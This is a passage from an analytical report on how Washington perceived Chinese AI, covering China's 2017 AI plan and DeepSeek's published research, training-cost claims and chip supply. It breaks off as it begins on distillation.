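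Ding tried to measure the gap by scoring countries on hardware, data, research and commercial activity. He gave China 17 points out of 100 and the United States 33. China led only in data, which would have had to count more than four times as much as each of the other factors for the two countries to tie. Ding called the index a first cut that depended on the figures available for both countries, but a gap that large was hard to reconcile with the headlines.

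Few of the alarmed reports considered how the country's earlier technology plans had turned out. New America pointed to China's campaigns for the "internet of things" in 2008 and big data in 2013, both of which seemed to have faded. The AI plan's targets were also vague. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* later suggested that even the plan's drafters might admit their dates were "educated guesses". Japan's Fifth Generation project had at least promised a number of inferences per second, but nobody can test whether a country is "in step" with the most advanced ones. The yuan targets depend on which companies count as AI companies, a distinction Ding found fuzzy.

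In the boldest misreading of China's plan, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most mental work. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retells the story from The New Yorker, including one official's conclusion that the claim was a sales pitch. The claim had little to do with the plan's text. Although the plan lists research into machines that learn by themselves and into brain-inspired AI, its targets concern industries and applications. In testimony to Congress published by Brookings (2026), a witness said that the plan and the later AI Plus programme aimed to spread AI through the economy.

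Some worried readers had read the plan carefully. Kania, who had helped to translate it, wrote that its detail and the money behind it made it more than rhetoric, and that China might surpass the United States. Creemers agreed that officials had committed real political capital to the plan and would put considerable resources into carrying it out. But he objected to reading it as a scheme for world domination, because the military was just one of its many concerns, as was the cost of caring for an ageing population.

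Much of what Americans overlooked was stated plainly in the plan. Its drafters wanted laws, ethical rules and safety assessments for AI by 2025, which Triolo and Webster called an unusually foresighted approach. They made open-source sharing one of their four basic principles, years before Chinese companies began releasing the weights of near-frontier models. They also named high-end chips as a weakness. In October 2017 China's science ministry announced a project for an AI chip 20 times better than Nvidia's M40 in performance and energy efficiency, which shows that it saw Nvidia as the company to catch. The United States did not broadly restrict China's access to advanced chips until October 2022.

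The alarmed readers also focused mainly on the state, although private companies were doing most of the AI work. In late 2017 the government named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to an AI "national team" and gave each a field to lead, such as self-driving cars for Baidu. All four were already working in those fields, and New America thought officials were keen to take credit for it. Triolo and Webster had written in August 2017 that private companies would doubtless put China among the leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, perhaps without much help from a government plan. DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models later startled Washington, did not yet exist when the government chose its team.

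## Published research: what could be known about DeepSeek before January 2025

DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, in eastern China, and the fund paid for its research. It had no televised match to make it famous, as AlphaGo had, but it published papers about its methods and released its models for free, and its founder gave two long interviews to a Chinese business outlet. A reader who followed this material could have known a good deal about DeepSeek before most of Washington had heard of it, though less than some people later claimed.

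### A hedge fund with 10,000 chips

Liang Wenfeng, who had studied AI at Zhejiang University, co-founded the fund High-Flyer in 2015. High-Flyer trades by algorithm, and such funds compete on fast computers and the engineering that gets the most out of them. American AI laboratories recruit engineers from the same industry, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

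In 2019 High-Flyer set up an AI company, which built a cluster of 1,100 chips for about 200 million yuan. Two years later it spent 1 billion yuan on a second cluster with about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, then the best AI chips on sale. Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, reported all this for the Chinese outlet Waves on 23 May 2023, the month in which the fund named its new AI company DeepSeek. Yu cited another Chinese publication's count that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 such chips, the number many people considered the minimum for training a large model from scratch. Liang told Yu that he was aiming for AGI, would not build applications, and planned to publish most of his results.

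In May 2023, a reader could have identified DeepSeek as one of very few Chinese companies with enough hardware to train a large model. Predicting its success would have been rash, because DeepSeek had not released a model and was still hiring, mostly recent graduates, and Liang admitted that venture capitalists were wary of funding research with no quick return. One of his business partners, whom Fortune (2025) quoted from the Financial Times, remembered a nerdy man who wanted 10,000 chips but could not explain his vision. The partner had thought that only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could do such a thing.

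### V2 and the price cuts of May 2024

In January 2024 DeepSeek published a paper on its version of a design called mixture of experts. A model of this kind contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a scoring step picks a few of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). This saves computing power because most of the model is not used for any given token. Google had already used the idea for translation in 2020.

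In May DeepSeek released V2, which combined this design with one of its own. To produce each new token, a language model uses information about all the earlier ones, normally stored as two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value. V2 stored a single shorter list for each token and rebuilt the key and value from it, which cut the memory needed to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. V2 cost 1 yuan per million tokens to use, about a seventh of the price of Meta's Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

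Zhipu AI, another Chinese startup, lowered one of its prices five days later. ByteDance then cut the price of its flagship model to match DeepSeek's, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Liang described the price war to Waves in July 2024, in an interview that the newsletter ChinaTalk later translated as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. Companies often sell at a loss to win customers, as Liang thought his bigger rivals were doing, so a low price proves little by itself. But DeepSeek's paper gave a technical reason for its price, and Liang said the company still made a small profit.

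By the summer of 2024 a competent reader could have concluded that DeepSeek was doing original work. It had changed a central part of the standard language-model design, and much richer companies had felt they had to respond. At the time, the chief analyst of SemiAnalysis thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year, and a former OpenAI employee copied DeepSeek's training set-up for his own models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected Chinese models to become as formidable as Chinese drones and electric cars.

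In the same interview, Liang also gave reasons for caution. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice the computing power of the world's leaders because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and that getting less out of their data doubled this again, to four times. He also said that money had never been his problem, but that bans on advanced chips were. Anyone who took him at his word would have expected DeepSeek to narrow the gap, but not to match OpenAI's best released model within six months.

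### From the November preview to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In November DeepSeek let the public try its own reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, but did not yet release the weights or a paper. ChinaTalk soon published its translation of the July interview. In the introduction, it reported that DeepSeek's model had beaten o1 on several reasoning benchmarks and called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch".

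This was the clearest sign before January, and it was in English and free to read. DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's newest advance in about ten weeks, at least on some tests. Outsiders did not know how DeepSeek had done it or whether the preview was as good on other tasks, but they could have warned that a Chinese company was at most a few months behind in reasoning models. By New Year's Eve the story had reached a general technology blog, in ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024), though the last word of the title suggests the writer was skeptical.

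In late December DeepSeek released V3 along with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek had pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months. The report described how its engineers kept the chips calculating while data travelled between them. This was useful because the connections between DeepSeek's chips had been slowed to comply with American export controls. On DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

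DeepSeek also wrote in the report's introduction that it had improved V3's reasoning by training it on outputs from its "R1 series" of models. Readers could therefore tell by the end of December that DeepSeek had a strong new base model and reasoning models already good enough to help train it. They could reasonably expect a full reasoning model built on V3, although the report gave no date.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper explained how DeepSeek had first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for good results. The model produced 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded those that were correct and in the right format. The training method then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

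advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers were correct and earned 1 point while the others earned 0, the average would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer would get an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training would make answers like the correct ones more likely. The method did not require anyone to write model solutions. DeepSeek's researchers had published it in 2024, in a paper on mathematics.

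R1-Zero learned to check its work and try other approaches, but its output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore added some written examples and further rounds of training to produce R1.

Because DeepSeek had explained its method, others could try it. On 25 January researchers in Hong Kong reported training a much smaller model in a similar way, on only 8,000 mathematics problems. Its score on a hard American school competition rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025), written for Britain's Alan Turing Institute. So two days before technology shares fell, there was already outside evidence that the method worked.

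### Who noticed and who was surprised

Many AI researchers had been following the company. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford who studies intelligence, attended a meeting with the university's AI faculty a couple of weeks after the news broke. She said in a Hoover Institution (2025) podcast, recorded on 2 July, that none of them was surprised, because they had followed DeepSeek for a couple of years. Her host, the China specialist Elizabeth Economy, had heard the same from people at American AI companies. Experts seldom volunteer that something surprised them, so these accounts deserve some caution, but the praise for V2 in 2024 supports them.

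US military personnel began downloading an earlier release of DeepSeek's code to their workstations in the autumn of 2024, according to a Bloomberg report carried in The Star, *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek's chatbot for days before block* (2025). The report's anonymous source said that security teams raised no concerns because the connection to China was not clear to them. Defense Department employees did not use the new chatbot until January 2025, when they connected to Chinese servers for at least two days before the department moved to block it on 28 January. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief places the chatbot's use in the autumn and infers that some national security staff knew of DeepSeek's capabilities early. The Bloomberg report does not support that inference, since downloading code does not show that anyone had assessed it.

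The Chinese government had noticed DeepSeek by the day R1 came out. On 20 January Liang was one of nine people who spoke at a closed meeting with Premier Li Qiang, according to a Reuters profile in the Gulf Daily News.

R1 took nearly a week to break through in the Western media, the technology policy specialist Jimmy Goodrich recalled in a 12 February interview, *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek’s Sputnik Moment* (Goodrich, 2025). He said that the Americans had thought they were two years ahead and that three to six months now seemed more likely. On 27 January President Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries", though he also thought cheaper AI was a positive development. Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* reported that Senator John Cornyn said that week that American companies could build on the technology if it was valid,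 while Senator Ted Cruz blamed the Biden administration's policies.

In June, OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan called it a "jarring moment" for her company, its competitors and the government, according to The Washington Times. Her account and Economy's may both be right, though they seem to conflict. Researchers at the laboratories could have known DeepSeek's papers well while the company as a whole, including the people who briefed officials, still expected its nearest rival to be American.

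There is less direct evidence that officials were surprised. The Cipher Brief's article doesn't name any of the policymakers who said they were. Trump was addressing industry, not describing his briefings. He had also been in office for only a week, so most warnings from 2024 would have gone to Biden's officials.

### The case that this was an intelligence failure

The Cipher Brief published the fullest version of the charge. It argued that, since officials were surprised, the agencies, whatever they knew about DeepSeek, had not warned of what the company had achieved and what it meant for American competitiveness.

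The article first blames the agencies' priorities, since most of their collection and analysis still went to traditional security threats and too little to commercial technology. It also blames their rules, which treated asking an American company about AI as foreign intelligence collection and required intelligence officers to clear a demanding review first. Finally, the article argues that analysts missed a clue in local policy. Hangzhou offered model developers up to 250 million yuan a year in vouchers for computing power, the largest such scheme in China, so anyone tracking Chinese AI policy should have been watching the city's companies.

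Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Zegart argued in a Fox News article that American spy agencies had always focused on other countries and had never become good at comparing foreign technology with America's. It is hard to judge whether a Chinese model is near the frontier without knowing where the frontier is, and private companies held most of that knowledge.

Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told a House subcommittee on 8 April 2025 that DeepSeek's research had been public and its reliance on American chips known, yet its impact had caught Washington off guard (*Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, 2025). As a result, he argued, the first American reaction relied on DeepSeek's own account of its models. He blamed a shortage of technical staff, and wanted the government to hire people who had worked on frontier-scale models and have them use papers, code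 and other signs to predict, before release, what foreign models could do.

Langan Riekhof and Lin thought officials had met too rarely with researchers who had a more accurate picture of Chinese AI. They also called the episode a failure of imagination, because China watchers assumed that weaker chips would mean weaker models and did not consider that engineers might rewrite their software to suit the chips they had. Programmers had known how to do this for decades but had lost interest while hardware kept getting cheaper. This criticism fits the public record well, because DeepSeek's papers explained how V2 saved memory and how V3 worked around slow connections between chips.

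The argument about Hangzhou is much weaker. Hangzhou's voucher budget for a year was a quarter of what High-Flyer had spent on its second cluster, and High-Flyer had bought those chips by 2022, before DeepSeek existed. Goodrich described DeepSeek as an outlier with no strong connection to the government. The 2023 report that a hedge fund owned 10,000 A100s was a better lead.

### The replies

The critics' first problem is that much of the agencies' work is classified, which makes it hard to tell what they knew, as The Cipher Brief concedes in its own article. Chip Usher, who directs intelligence work at the Special Competitive Studies Project, said in The Cipher Brief's *Expert Q&A* that he had not seen the agencies' reporting, but guessed from the reactions of policymakers and the market that the agencies had not identified DeepSeek as close to a breakthrough. The market's reaction is not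 evidence of this, since investors do not receive secret reports. Policymakers' reactions are only slightly better evidence because, as Langan Riekhof and Lin point out, officials who have been warned can still be surprised if the warning came too early, seemed improbable, or competed with something more urgent. Usher's organisation had also been calling for more spending on this kind of intelligence before DeepSeek became famous.

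Zegart said flatly that DeepSeek surprised the CIA, but she did not explain how she knew. The secrecy of the agencies' work is not evidence that they anticipated DeepSeek, either. Only their 2024 reports could settle what they told officials, and those are not public.

The second reply is that people single out DeepSeek from many companies in hindsight. Waves counted seven leading Chinese startups building large models in 2024, besides ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5 on the same day DeepSeek released R1 and reported similar scores on reasoning tests. iFlytek had announced a reasoning model five days earlier. If Moonshot had become famous instead, writers would surely have found early signs in its history too.

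This is a good defence against the charge that the agencies should have singled out DeepSeek. It does not excuse any failure to foresee Chinese reasoning models. That forecast was easier to make because several companies were capable of building one, and it would have been correct whichever of them did so first. Eleven is also a small number of companies to examine.

The third reply is that there was no secret to find. CSIS argued that DeepSeek's gains in performance and cost continued a long trend, and that the only surprise was that a Chinese laboratory had made them. It cited Epoch AI's estimate that better algorithms and designs improve AI's performance about threefold every year, even without more computing power. In the collection edited by Froman, Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations likewise found it unsurprising that Chinese companies were trying to get around their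 lack of chips. Fist put DeepSeek's most impressive work about eight months behind the best American models and thought that comparing it to Sputnik exaggerated the achievement.

If this is right, more spies would have made little difference. That would excuse the people who collect intelligence, but not the analysts, who are supposed to tell officials which public facts matter. Someone needed to point out that the general trend now included a Chinese company, though it is less clear that this was the intelligence agencies' job. Fist suggested giving the job to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, which does not collect intelligence but can hire technical experts more easily than many other agencies.

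### What papers reveal and what they leave out

Papers are unusually good evidence of how a rival works. Outsiders can test a published method, as the Hong Kong team did, and American researchers later reproduced some of the V3 and R1 results, according to CSIS. Papers also list their authors, which allowed Zegart and Johnston, in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek*, to trace the careers of more than 200 people named on the company's five main papers. More than half had never trained outside China, and 31 had worked on all five papers. Such research can also check a founder's claims. Liang had told Waves that nobody on the V2 team had come back from abroad. Zegart found that 49 of the researchers on the five papers had spent time in the United States, mostly for a single year. They may not have worked on V2, but DeepSeek was less home-grown than readers of the interview might have assumed.

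The main weakness of papers is timing. DeepSeek's papers on V3 and R1 came out with the models, so they gave no advance notice. Its papers on individual techniques came earlier, describing its mixture-of-experts design four months before V2 and its reinforcement learning method well before R1. Papers are therefore little use for predicting a release date, but they can support strategic warning by showing what a company is becoming able to do.

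Authors also decide what to leave out. The V3 report gave the amount of training data and called the data diverse and high-quality, but did not say where it came from. Mercer and her colleagues found the lack of detail frustrating. DeepSeek did state that its cost figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers missed this. Papers can also change after publication. DeepSeek first reported that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 competition had risen from 15.6% to 71.0%, and a later version of the paper changed the second figure to 77.9%.

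Liang told Waves that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and that publishing earned it respect and gave talented engineers a sense of accomplishment. These motives are a reason to expect real results in the papers, since other engineers would quickly notice fakes, but also to expect the company to show its best work. Companies that publish less are harder to judge, and an analyst who relies on papers may underrate them.

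American laboratories had stopped publishing much of their work. Some of DeepSeek's innovations were new, but CSIS found that American companies had already discovered others and kept them private. Someone who knew only the published literature would have credited DeepSeek with too many firsts, and might have gone from ignoring the company to overrating it.

The hardest task is to tell which paper matters. Mercer and her colleagues describe a flurry of papers on mixture of experts in 2024, and in January of that year an outsider had little reason to choose DeepSeek's over the rest. They added that V3 did not come out of nowhere, but that this was clear only "with 20/20 hindsight". Langan Riekhof and Lin also regard picking out the important work as the fundamental difficulty, because papers, patents and business news give early warning of far more technologies than anyone can follow.

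An analyst could see that DeepSeek-V2 was different without following the mathematics. People at rival laboratories praised it, and ByteDance cut its prices to match. Rivals can lose money or embarrass themselves by reacting this way mistakenly, so their reactions are a better guide for non-specialists than a paper's own claims. But non-specialists need someone to tell them about these reactions. Brian Chau, who writes From the New World, estimated that common knowledge among researchers and companies takes about two years to reach Washington.

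### Overlooked by some, misread by others

By December 2024 the public record was enough to support a warning that a Chinese company would probably match OpenAI's released reasoning model within months, even though DeepSeek kept some things private, including its training data and the full strength of the unreleased R1.

Most of Washington's policy community seems to have overlooked DeepSeek's published research. The Pentagon is the clearest example, because DeepSeek's code was already on its computers. People who did know about Chinese AI were more likely to misjudge it than to overlook it. OpenAI had expected an American laboratory to catch up first, and many China watchers thought the chip shortage would limit Chinese laboratories more than it did.

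How harshly to judge those who overlooked DeepSeek depends on the date. In 2023 outsiders could see only that it had money, chips and ambition. After V2 came out in May 2024, AI specialists had good reason to watch it. From the November preview onwards, so did anyone whose job was to follow Chinese AI. That left about two months for a warning to reach officials before R1 was released. Those months fell during the US presidential transition, when one set of officials was preparing to leave and the next had not yet taken office.

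## Cost, chips and copied outputs: claims that could not be checked

DeepSeek had published its methods, so other researchers could test them. But they could not check what its models had cost, which chips it owned or where its training data came from, and Americans argued about all three long after R1 came out. Cost drew the most attention at first because a figure of under $6 million had helped set off the market fall of January 2025.

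### What the $5.6 million paid for

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek counted the hours its Nvidia H800 chips had worked on V3 and multiplied them by $2, its assumed price for renting one H800 for an hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
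| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Market rent is a sensible way to price a single run, even on chips a company already owns. Denain and Wu (2026) also use it in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI. Their range of $1.50 to $3 an hour would put V3 between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

Outsiders can partly check the chip-hours. Anyone who downloads V3 can see that it uses 37 billion weights for each token. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per token for each weight in use, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 3.3 trillion trillion calculations. Over 2,664,000 chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion a second per chip, or 23% of an H800's top speed in the low-precision arithmetic DeepSeek used. Denain and Wu assume that H800s reach 15% to 35% of top speed in pre-training, so the claim is plausible.

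Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, noted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that outsiders can verify a model's size but not how many tokens its developer trained it on. If DeepSeek had understated both the tokens and the hours, the calculation would still be consistent. Amodei did not suggest that it had and took the figure at face value.

The bigger problem was what people compared the figure with, because it excludes earlier research and test runs, which are expensive. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek Debates*, written for SemiAnalysis, that the memory-saving method in V2 had taken a team several months, along with the chips for its experiments. V3's final run never had to restart, but the figure leaves out ideas that failed before that run began. It also leaves out the cost of buying the chips and the salaries of about 150 employees,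 some of whom had reportedly been offered more than $1.3 million. It seems to exclude the training of the early R1-series model that helped to teach V3 as well.

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 itself in January 2025. Patel and colleagues thought this was deliberate, because the number would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than people believed. Amodei guessed that R1 had probably been very cheap to make once V3 existed. DeepSeek published the cost that September, with the version of *DeepSeek-R1* that appeared in Nature. It had run 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, and had used another 5,000 chip-hours to make training examples. That came to 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

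This supports Amodei's guess, although the number is again DeepSeek's own. It leaves out the cost of V3, of the preparatory experiments on a smaller model, and of the people who rewrote and checked some of the training examples. Even so, Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) said in its subheading that the company had made R1 for $300,000, and explained only in the article that the base model had cost about $6 million more. The two training runs together cost $5.87 million.

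### Comparing like with like

In January 2025, readers compared the cost of one DeepSeek training run with the billions that American companies were spending in total. They misread the figure, since DeepSeek had said it covered only that run. But DeepSeek did not disclose its total spending, so outsiders had to estimate it.

Patel and colleagues were confident that DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, had spent well over $500 million on chips. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that running them cost another $944 million. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party put DeepSeek's initial funding from High-Flyer at $420 million. These totals don't measure the cost of a model any better than the $5.6 million figure does, because servers last for years and High-Flyer also used them for trading.

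Cost estimates for American training runs need the same care. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites estimates from Stanford's AI Index of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On these figures, Llama cost 30 times as much as V3. But the programmer Simon Willison compared chip-hours and found that Llama used 30.84 million, 11 times as many as V3. At DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour, Llama would have cost about $62 million, so most of the apparent gap came from pricing the chips differently.

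The remaining factor of 11 arises because Llama uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, while the two models trained on about the same amount of text. DeepSeek's saving was therefore real, and it came largely from the mixture-of-experts design the company had described publicly a year earlier. Llama was also an unusually expensive model to compare with V3. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered better than V3, had cost "a few $10M's", perhaps four to seven times V3's figure.

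Research spending can also be compared, although the data are thinner. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Its figures, which included projections for the last quarter, came from OpenAI investor documents that journalists had seen. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up only 9.6% of that sum, compared with 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to disclose their computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

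If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, its $5.87 million of final runs would imply roughly $26 million to $61 million of computing for research and training together. This estimate is rough because it rests on only three companies, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without one video model whose cost is very uncertain.

| What is being compared | DeepSeek | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours for one model | 2.8 million (V3) | 30.8 million (Llama 3.1 405B) |
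| The same hours at $2 each | $5.6 million | $62 million |
| Research and development computing over a year | Not published | OpenAI about $5 billion; Z.ai $216 million; MiniMax $141 million |
| All servers | About $1.6 billion, by an outside estimate | Leading American companies had perhaps two to three times as many chips, by Amodei's guess |

### Whether the cost was already falling

Amodei's essay appeared in the week of the market fall. He praised V3's engineering and thought it should have attracted attention a month before R1 did, but he denied that it had changed the economics of AI. Developers keep finding better designs, software and hardware, so the cost of training a model to any given standard falls every year. His team had estimated in 2020 that better algorithms alone cut this cost by a factor of 1.68 a year. By 2025 he guessed that all the improvements together cut it by a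 factor of about four a year.

American companies had trained GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly a year before V3. At a fourfold yearly fall, a developer with no special breakthrough should have been able to match them for a quarter of the cost. Amodei also thought V3 was worse than those models, by an amount worth a factor of two in training cost. Putting the two together gives:

expected cost of V3 = cost of the American model ÷ (4 × 2)

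V3 was therefore on trend if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost $45 million, and more expensive than the trend if Sonnet had cost less. Since Sonnet cost a few tens of millions, Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best". He considered it new that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

He had a stake in the dispute, because Anthropic competed with DeepSeek and he was arguing for stricter export controls. He also declined to give Sonnet's exact cost, so his argument, like DeepSeek's, depended on a private number.

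Later estimates of the trend vary widely. Epoch AI's figure of about threefold a year covers only pre-training, and later improvements to the models would raise it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found about threefold for algorithms, and a forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), notes how closely such figures agree with Amodei's guess. Other work has found much faster progress. Epoch AI later concluded that the computing needed for a given ability falls severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but warned that some estimates could change almost tenfold under different statistical assumptions. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at the models that had reached each level of ability with the least computing so far, and found that the requirement halved every two months.

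Amodei's formula shows how much the choice matters:

| Yearly fall in training cost | V3 was on trend if the year-old American model cost |
|---|---|
| 3 times | $33 million |
| 4 times (Amodei) | $45 million |
| 10 times | $112 million |
| 60 times (MIRI) | $669 million |

V3 was well behind the trend at the faster rates and close to it at the threefold rate. These estimates probably draw partly on DeepSeek's own reported chip-hours, so they are not a fully independent test.

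The factor of two is the less certain assumption, because it depends on the task. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 50.8% of the software problems in one test and V3 fixed 42.0%, but that V3 scored 39.2% on a difficult school mathematics competition and Sonnet 16.0%. If the models are considered equally good, the factor of two disappears, and V3 would be on trend only if Sonnet had cost about $22 million. In that case DeepSeek was probably somewhat ahead of the trend. With or without the factor of two, the figures do not support the idea that DeepSeek had made frontier AI hundreds of times cheaper.

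The price users pay follows a separate trend from the cost of training, so it cannot be used to test a claim about training. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. According to Taboga, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, and OpenAI charged $60 for its preview of o1. R1 was therefore 27 times cheaper than a model released four months earlier. Over that time, the trend would have cut the price a little more than twofold.

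But a price includes whatever profit the seller can get, and OpenAI had been almost alone in selling reasoning models. Patel and colleagues pointed out that a month before R1, Google had released an even cheaper reasoning model that beat R1 on the few benchmarks Google reported. Google's model received almost none of the attention that R1 did. Patel and colleagues also suspected that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers.

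### Which chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek said it had trained V3 and R1 on H800s, a chip that American officials had not expected Nvidia to make. The October 2022 export controls restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and connection speed. CSIS reports that officials assumed Nvidia would need years to design a chip around the limits. Instead, Nvidia slowed the connections on its existing designs and kept selling to China. Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not ban the modified chips until October 2023, so DeepSeek could buy H800s legally until then.

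There is good technical evidence that DeepSeek used H800s. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson's point that many of DeepSeek's design choices are ideal for chips with slow connections. Its engineers also wrote some instructions below the level of Nvidia's usual software, which is difficult and rarely worth the trouble. DeepSeek therefore probably had many H800s, but this evidence can't show that it had no other chips. The company had a strong motive to keep quiet about any H100s it had, because Nvidia could never legally sell that faster chip to China.

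Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, including around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with most of the rest being H20s, another model made for China. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources, according to CSIS. People repeating the claim soon dropped its details. Amodei said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, then corrected himself in his essay.

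In April 2025 the House committee published four findings about DeepSeek. Outsiders could test two of them. The security firm Feroot had found code in DeepSeek's login page that linked to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, though nobody had confirmed how much data went there. Anyone could also ask the chatbot about Taiwan or Hong Kong and see it refuse to answer or repeat the official line, as it reportedly did in 85% of cases involving sensitive subjects. The other two findings, on chips and copying, are more relevant to how DeepSeek had caught up, but they are much harder to check.

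The committee said that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that the United States had by then restricted. Its total of at least 60,000 was SemiAnalysis's estimate, including High-Flyer's 10,000 older A100s, and the committee had not confirmed it. The restricted chips included some that had been legal when DeepSeek got them. High-Flyer had bought its A100s before the controls, Nvidia could sell H800s to China until October 2023, and it could still sell H20s there when R1 came out. Only the 10,000 H100s, a sixth of the total, would clearly have been illegal to send to China.

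The committee also cited Nvidia's accounts, in which Singapore's share of sales rose as China's fell, although less than 2% of Nvidia's revenue came from goods shipped to Singapore. Police there had charged three people with illegally exporting chips. The committee connected the case to DeepSeek, while CSIS described it only as smuggling to China.

In June 2025, American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s acquired after the export controls began, according to a later Reuters story on CTV News. An official also said that the company had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither statement is strong evidence, because the officials were unnamed and Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China. Three months later, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned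 A100s and said it had used them to prepare for R1.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and R1 on 512 | DeepSeek's papers, supported by its design choices |
| High-Flyer or DeepSeek owned A100s | Chinese press reports from 2023; DeepSeek's statement in 2025 |
| DeepSeek had about 10,000 H100s | Unnamed industry sources, through SemiAnalysis |
| DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips | The House committee, repeating SemiAnalysis |
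| DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and tried to use shell companies | Unnamed American officials |
| Nvidia billed far more to Singapore than it shipped there | Nvidia's published accounts |
| Huawei obtained over 2 million chip dies from TSMC | Unnamed officials, through CSIS |

The last claim in the table is about China's wider chip supply, which may matter more than anything DeepSeek owned. Officials told CSIS that shell companies acting for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, had ordered over 2 million AI chip dies from TSMC. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing. An unnamed Taiwanese official admitted to The New York Times that chips had reached Huawei, but the 2 million figure comes only from the officials CSIS spoke to.

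Huawei puts two dies into each Ascend 910C chip, and about 75% of the chips survive assembly, so 2 million dies would make around 750,000 chips. DeepSeek had reportedly judged the 910C unattractive for training but about 60% as good as an H100 for running finished models. The 750,000 chips would therefore be equivalent to about 450,000 H100s for running models, a supply that an analyst counting only Nvidia's sales would have missed.

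The dispute over DeepSeek's chips hardly affects the $5.6 million figure. The H100 and H800 can do the same number of calculations but differ in connection speed, so a run on H100s would not have cost a very different amount. The dispute does affect the lesson for export controls. If DeepSeek relied on H800s, the controls had been badly drawn for a year, and if it relied on H100s, officials were failing to enforce them. Both failures may have occurred. CSIS reports that in 2024 The Information interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each of which had evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

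### Why distillation is hard to prove

Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is routine within a company. *DeepSeek-R1* describes using about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by DeepSeek's own reasoning model, to teach reasoning to six smaller models built by Alibaba and Meta. The controversy is over whether DeepSeek also trained on outputs from OpenAI, whose terms forbid customers to use them to build competing models.

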